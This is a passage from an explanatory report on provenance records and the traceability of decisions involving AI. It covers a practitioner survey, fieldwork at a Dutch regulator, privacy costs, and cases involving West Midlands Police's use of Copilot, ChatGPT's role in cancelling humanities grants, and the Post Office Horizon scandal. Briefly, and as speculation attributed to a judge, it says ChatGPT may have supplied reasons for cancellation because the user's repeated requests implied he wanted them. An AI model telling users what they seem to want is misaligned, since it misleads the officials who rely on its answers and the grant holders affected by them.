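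Chappidi and colleagues argue that the same process occurs when organizations keep records for accountability. They give the example of a company that requires staff to come to the office and counts entries by electronic badge. Some employees respond by "coffee badging", or going in briefly and then leaving. According to a press report they cite, Amazon then began to require visits of at least two hours. Enforcing that rule requires recording when people leave, so evasion led to more recording.

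### A survey of 100 practitioners

To see whether this happens in practice, Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. They first recruited 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. From this group, they invited those who said they had worked with algorithmic systems, stopping at 100 responses.

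| Answer | Respondents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The organization automatically records information about its system | 87 |
| It keeps some records by hand | 47 |
| It uses records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74 |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
| It keeps records to comply with laws and regulations | 31 |
| It has found problems in its records | 16 |
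| Someone outside has queried or challenged its records | 11 |
| Record-keeping changed the organization | 58 |
| Employees have resisted or evaded record-keeping | 23 |

Of the 58 respondents who reported a change in their organization, 50 called it positive. They mentioned better compliance, efficiency and employee wellbeing, and one said that staff had become more careful when recording customers' details. These self-reports suggest that record-keeping can improve work as well as distort it.

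More respondents said their organizations used records to manage staff than said they kept them to comply with the law. One respondent described an "Orwellian feeling", and others said employees had become depressed or less active. If a housing office introduces records for the benefit of applicants, supervisors may well find other uses for them.

Only 11 respondents knew of an outside query or challenge. Few of these records seem to have faced what Bovens calls a forum, so the survey can't show how well they would withstand a forum's scrutiny. Sixteen said their organizations had found problems in their own records, including missing details, irrelevant information and inconsistencies.

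Resistance ranged from grumbling to deception. In the most serious case reported, staff made mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. An auditor who looked only at the current data would see nothing wrong. A log that staff couldn't alter would show both changes, and comparing the data with a copy from a few weeks earlier would reveal the first.

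The account is an unverified self-report from one anonymous respondent, and all the other answers are self-reports too. The respondents came from an online panel, and most had five years' experience or less. Recruitment favored people who work with software over people who work with applicants. Some respondents probably knew little about their organization's legal duties or its dealings with auditors.

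The figure of 23 is the number of respondents who said some employees had resisted, not the percentage of employees who do. Even in a random sample of 100, a result of 23% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. People who evade record-keeping also tend to hide it, which would make the figure too low. The survey is good evidence that resistance happens in a variety of organizations, but weak evidence of how common it is.

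### Inside a Dutch regulator

*Improvising Accountability* (Gagua, 2025) reports on a year and a half of fieldwork in a Dutch regulatory agency that was developing AI to help choose which inspections to carry out. Fieldwork can reveal things a questionnaire would miss. Ana Gagua, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, studied two systems, one already built and one in development. Gagua interviewed 15 people, including data scientists, inspectors and managers, took part in five meetings, and read internal documents.

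Nobody at the Dutch agency was sure who owned some of the records. One manager said, "We thought legal was handling the risk documentation", while the legal team assumed that the manager's team had it. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 82% of respondents said that someone in their organization was responsible for making sure that people followed record-keeping procedures. The manager and a lawyer at the agency might both have said yes, each with the other in mind, so the survey's figure may overstate how many organizations have a working arrangement.

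The agency's staff also tried to build an explanation tool from SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output, but then realized that most users didn't understand the values. The provenance explanations still lack this kind of contact with their intended users.

Where no formal process existed, staff wrote their own guidelines, tried them and adjusted them. Gagua sees this as resilience, not failure, and doubts that more formal procedures are always the answer. That may be right for a team developing a new system, but it's less reassuring for housing applicants, since two people with the same complaint could get different records if their caseworkers followed different guidelines. The findings come from a single agency and Gagua calls them preliminary, but they show how a gap in the records can arise without anyone resisting or hiding anything.

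### Privacy costs for applicants and staff

A record that helps one applicant may expose personal information about many others. The sample loan graph by Huynh and colleagues contains the borrower's income, job title, years of employment, credit balance and part of a postal code, as well as the loan officer's staff number. A graph of a housing case could also contain medical reports and the reason someone had to leave their last home.

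Chappidi and colleagues draw on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information is appropriate to collect in a particular setting and whether it goes only to people appropriate to that setting. An applicant who gives the housing office a medical report probably expects the caseworker to read it, but may not expect an outside auditor or the hardship team to find it by following links in a graph. Only 18% of the survey's respondents considered data reuse a concern in their record-keeping.

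Data protection law in many countries lets organizations keep only the records that a stated purpose requires, and only for as long as necessary. But organizations that don't know what an investigator might ask have a reason to collect everything. Deleting too much also does harm. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British case in which a police face recognition system protected people's privacy by deleting the images of anyone it didn't recognize, which made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

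The office would have to keep records on every refused applicant because it can't know in advance who will appeal, even though perhaps only a handful would do so in any month. If it later finds an error that affects many cases, it can use the same records to identify people who had a good case but never appealed. Those people may benefit most from the record-keeping.

The added burden on applicants can be fairly small, because the office already holds the case file and the provenance record can refer to documents by identifier and version without copying their contents. The office would then have to keep those documents for as long as an appeal is possible and control who can follow the links to them.

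The burden on staff depends more on how much the office records and who sees it. An appeal panel needs to know who edited the recommendation, what they changed and who approved it. None of the ten questions in *Record Sufficiency* requires a keystroke log, and even the time a manager spent on an approval can be interpreted in several ways. Detailed monitoring would therefore intrude greatly on staff for an uncertain benefit to applicants.

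Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organizations limit how they use such records to monitor employees, and regularly check that the recorded steps still match the real work. Both measures also matter to applicants. A caseworker who expects a supervisor to use the record against them has a reason to make it look good, and the applicant might then receive an account of checks that nobody made.

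## Cases in which a decision could not be traced

In two recent cases, outsiders had to work out how a public body had used AI in a decision because the official account was wrong or incomplete. Police in England recommended a ban on visiting football fans and later defended it in a report that included a false statement from an AI assistant. In the United States, officials used ChatGPT while choosing which humanities grants to cancel, and the government's first set of court documents didn't mention it. In a third case, which didn't involve AI, courts trying people who ran British post offices relied on computer records that could be wrong about who had made a transaction.

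### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans

On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council advised Aston Villa not to sell tickets to fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for the clubs' match on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended this, largely because of disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier. After strong public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, and the police gave it a written report. The report cited a November 2023 match against West Ham as Maccabi's most recent in the UK, but no such match took place.

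The chief constable, Craig Guildford, twice told a parliamentary committee that the error didn't come from AI. On 1 December, he attributed it to "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026, he said it came from a Google search and that the force didn't use AI. But someone else at the force told police inspectors that the error came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Guildford then corrected his account and later retired. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing and that he did not intentionally mislead MPs, but that a chief constable should have checked.

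In a letter to the committee, Guildford (2026) explained how the false match got into the report:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | The force's intelligence manager uses Copilot to look up Maccabi's last match in the UK, and emails the result to the silver commander, who is in charge of tactics |
| Not given | The silver commander notes it in the plan for the match |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager includes it in a briefing to the first "gold" meeting, which sets the strategy |
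| 23 October | It appears in the written report for the advisory group |

PROV could easily have held most of this:

```
wasAssociatedWith(search, copilot, -)
wasAssociatedWith(search, intelligenceManager, -)
wasGeneratedBy(result, search, -)
wasDerivedFrom(email, result)
wasDerivedFrom(silverPlan, email)
```

The last step is less certain because the letter doesn't show whether the report's author copied the match from the plan, the email or somewhere else. With a complete chain, Guildford's staff could have found Copilot with one query before the first hearing. But somebody would have had to enter the first line. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorized, and an employee has little reason to record using an unauthorized tool. Observed capture on the employee's computer would probably have been more reliable.

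The false match probably had little direct effect on the ban. The police didn't mention it in their spoken briefings before the advisory group's decision. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, could check this for *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* because the group's meetings had been recorded. Cooke adds that the senior officers would still have had the inaccurate information in mind when they decided what to recommend.

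Other information from AI did reach the group in time. On 9 October, its chair asked the police for a clearer rationale. The reply, a day later, contained claims about the disorder in Amsterdam, and the committee found that some of them came from an AI search. It doesn't identify which ones. The three claims below, all from the written report, show why that matters:

| Claim | What Cooke found | Known origin |
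|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match | Copilot |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They told inspectors it was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris | Guildford called the figure a "professional assumption" |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group | Not public |

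As with the false tenancy, each claim would need its own identifier in a PROV graph.

On 1 October, a chief inspector held a video meeting with Dutch commanders, and the police later relied heavily on what they understood the Dutch to have said. Nobody recorded the meeting. The chief inspector took handwritten notes and briefed the silver commander that day and the gold commander the next morning. By the time the chief inspector typed the notes into an email on 9 October, the police had already asked the group to review whether away fans should attend. The chief inspector did not keep the original notes. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said, and probably nobody now can. PROV could have recorded that the notes existed, that the email derived from them and when the chief inspector disposed of them, but not their contents.

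Accounts also differ on who made the decision. The MP Valerie Vaz reports in *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police* that the Home Secretary said the chief constable took the final decision on the police recommendation. The elected commissioner who oversees the force said that the ban was the advisory group's decision, not the police's. Both statements can be true, and a PROV graph would record the recommendation and the decision as separate activities. But it wouldn't show how free the group was to disagree with the police. Cooke thought the police had argued so strongly that the group had "little or no option".

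Cooke's inspectors examined about 200 documents, interviewed 20 people and watched recordings of six meetings, and the inquiry still isn't over. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It has made no findings against them. The IOPC also wrote that the report of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, but the group had decided on the ban eight days earlier, so the report could only have supported the later reconsideration. A graph with dated events would make such mistakes about the order of events easier to catch.

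### ChatGPT and the canceled humanities grants

In early April 2025, the US government canceled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. The notices carried the name of NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald. According to one version, NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda, but the notice didn't explain how the grants had been chosen.

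Scholars and their associations sued. In May 2026, a federal court in New York ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that the officials behind them had no authority to make them. The government appealed in July. The judge, Colleen McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct what had happened:

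1. After the president ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021. The ratings were low, medium, high or "not applicable".
2. Justin Fox worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body. Fox gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of grants rated "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and be under 120 characters.
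3. Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in new lists. Each grant had a brief "DEI Rationale".
4. McDonald received the lists but didn't know that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales. On 1 April, McDonald objected to some of the cancellations by email, but told Fox "it's your decision".
5. Fox sent the notices from an address outside NEH. DOGE staff had typed McDonald's name as the signature.

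ChatGPT answered "yes" for a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes and for a project to recover damaged ancient Jewish texts.

This is the most successful reconstruction of the three, mainly because Fox had kept the prompt and the answers in a spreadsheet. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, published the spreadsheet with the other exhibits. It covers 1,162 grants, and each row pairs a description with ChatGPT's answer. It did much of the job of a provenance record, although nobody designed it as one.

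The government's original record for the court had 27 documents, all from NEH, and they didn't show who had selected the grants, by what criteria or with what tools. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* gives the number as 23.) In December 2025, McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete. One missing item was a shared spreadsheet that officials from several agencies had used for the review. The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January but withheld another 96, which McMahon then ordered it to hand over. McMahon also found that the government had not searched in good faith and had misrepresented the first set as complete.

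The additional records appear to have changed part of the outcome. In July 2025, before the records came out, McMahon found that the plaintiffs were not yet likely to prove that DOGE had acted without authority. The plaintiffs won on that point in 2026.

PROV could have held the descriptions, prompts, answers, lists and notices. It would have been less reliable on who made the decision, which was one of the main disputes. Software that took the author's name from the signature would have recorded:

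`wasAttributedTo(notice, mcdonald)`

McDonald had allowed the use of the name but did not write, sign or send the notices. The government nevertheless maintained that McDonald was the final decision-maker. If government staff had built the provenance graph, they might have recorded that Fox acted on McDonald's behalf, and a validator would have accepted it. The court relied on what people had written to one another at the time, such as McDonald's email.

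The records also don't show how much ChatGPT's answers mattered. Only about 40 of the grants made under the previous administration survived. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives one side's account, says that Fox and a colleague first selected grants for their supposed connection with DEI, then added the remaining ones that didn't match the new administration's priorities. If so, a "no" from ChatGPT would often not have saved a grant. A graph that accurately traced a notice to one of ChatGPT's answers could still wrongly suggest that the answer had decided the outcome.

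The records also don't show why ChatGPT answered as it did. Fox had not defined DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have supplied reasons because the repeated requests implied that the user wanted them. This is possible but speculative, and a one-sentence answer isn't enough to confirm it.

### Remote changes in the Post Office's Horizon system

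Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran post office branches, in cases that used evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Horizon had shown money missing from their branches. The Post Office prosecuted most of the sub-postmasters itself, and for years it denied that anyone could alter a branch's accounts remotely.

In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that faults in Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system, could create false shortfalls. He also found that staff at Fujitsu, which built and ran the system, could add transactions to a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that some of these could look as though the sub-postmaster had made them. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but the Post Office at first resisted disclosing it. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed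 hundreds of convictions linked to Horizon.

A sub-postmaster accused of theft had no practical way to trace a shortfall to a fault in Horizon or a remote change. If Horizon had produced PROV records, they could have contained the same error, naming the sub-postmaster as the agent for a transaction that a Fujitsu engineer had added. A log of Fujitsu's access, kept by someone outside Fujitsu, might have exposed the change.

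### Chatbot logs as public records

McMahon could read Fox's prompt because Fox had saved it in a spreadsheet. If someone asks a chatbot a question and copies one sentence of the answer into a report, the only record may be in the chatbot's log.

Journalists have begun to request such logs under public-records laws. In March 2025, *New Scientist* published some of the ChatGPT exchanges of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, after a freedom of information request. Later that year, reporters in Washington State used the state's records law to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from city governments. A housing applicant could also file a public-records request, but chats about an individual case would contain personal data. The applicant would probably do better to request their own data under privacy law.

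Either request works only if the organization still has the log. According to the Copilot policy of Kent Police, another English force, when a user attaches a document for Copilot to review, the system saves a copy in the user's online storage and keeps it on the same schedule as the other files there. Colleagues can't see what the user types, but auditors can, through Microsoft's Purview software. If the intelligence manager in the West Midlands used an account that the force controlled, a similar audit might have found the search before the first hearing. If an employee uses a personal account, the employer may have no log.

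Even a complete chatbot log contains only the user's questions and the chatbot's answers. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that the IOPC is investigating a senior detective in Derbyshire over the alleged use of Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases. A log could show whether and when the detective asked Copilot about a case. To find out whether an answer affected a decision, investigators would have to compare that answer with the case file and what the detective wrote afterwards.

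### Four types of break

The cases differ in where the trail broke, and most of them have more than one break.

| Type of break | Examples | Would PROV have held the missing link? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the use of AI where readers would look | Police leaders didn't learn of the Copilot search until January 2026; McDonald's lists didn't mention ChatGPT | Yes, if the user reported it or other software captured it |
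| A record existed, but nobody linked it to the decision | The email of 5 September with Copilot's result | Yes |
| The record was false or incomplete | Horizon's transactions; the signature on the grant notices; the lost notes of the Dutch meeting | Only if its source was accurate and complete |
| Someone withheld the record | Fox's spreadsheet; Fujitsu's error log | Yes, but someone could have withheld the PROV record too |

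PROV helps most when records exist but are not linked. West Midlands Police had the email all along, and also had official Dutch reports that contradicted some of its claims about Amsterdam. Links from each claim to its source would have made both easier to find. Someone would still have had to read the Dutch reports properly, and no data model can correct the confirmation bias that Cooke blames for much of what went wrong.

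When someone withholds a record, PROV can still help by showing that it exists. Suppose the government had given the court a graph with this statement but without the answers themselves:

`wasDerivedFrom(cancellationList, chatgptAnswers)`

With a provenance graph, the plaintiffs would have known what to ask for. Instead, they needed a court order and sworn testimony to learn that ChatGPT was involved. An official who wants to hide a document could also omit the statement about it from the graph, but that would mean falsifying the graph as well as withholding the document, which a court might punish more severely.

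False records are the hardest to deal with, because better links only make them look more credible. Second sources exposed two of them. Dutch police contradicted the West Midlands report, and McDonald's email contradicted the signature on the notices. In each case, the people whose account was in doubt either did not control the second source or had overlooked it.

### Decisions that nobody challenged

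These cases are poor evidence of how often decisions are untraceable. People with power or money pursued all three. The Home Secretary commissioned Cooke's inspection, national associations sued over the grants, and hundreds of sub-postmasters sued the Post Office together. Cigna's approval times became public only because journalists obtained internal documents. A single housing applicant couldn't expect inspectors to interview 20 people or a judge to order the release of 3,700 documents.

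The errors that come to light are the ones that outsiders can check. Any football fan can look up whether Maccabi played West Ham, but only the housing office can check whether an applicant has another tenancy, and the applicant may never learn that this was the reason for the refusal. A decision in which someone used AI, recorded nothing and made a mistake that nobody noticed would be the most complete failure of traceability, and it would never appear in a court judgment or a parliamentary report.

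Case reports also leave out successes. If a caseworker traces an error to an old register entry in ten minutes and corrects it, no newspaper will report the case. Case reports therefore can't show whether decisions that involve AI are harder to trace than others, or how many failures a provenance system would prevent.

A better estimate would require a sample of ordinary decisions, including undisputed ones. The housing office could pick 50 refusals at random and ask someone from outside the team to trace each important fact to its source document. The office would learn more about its own records from the share of facts that person could trace, and from where they got stuck, than from any of these scandals.
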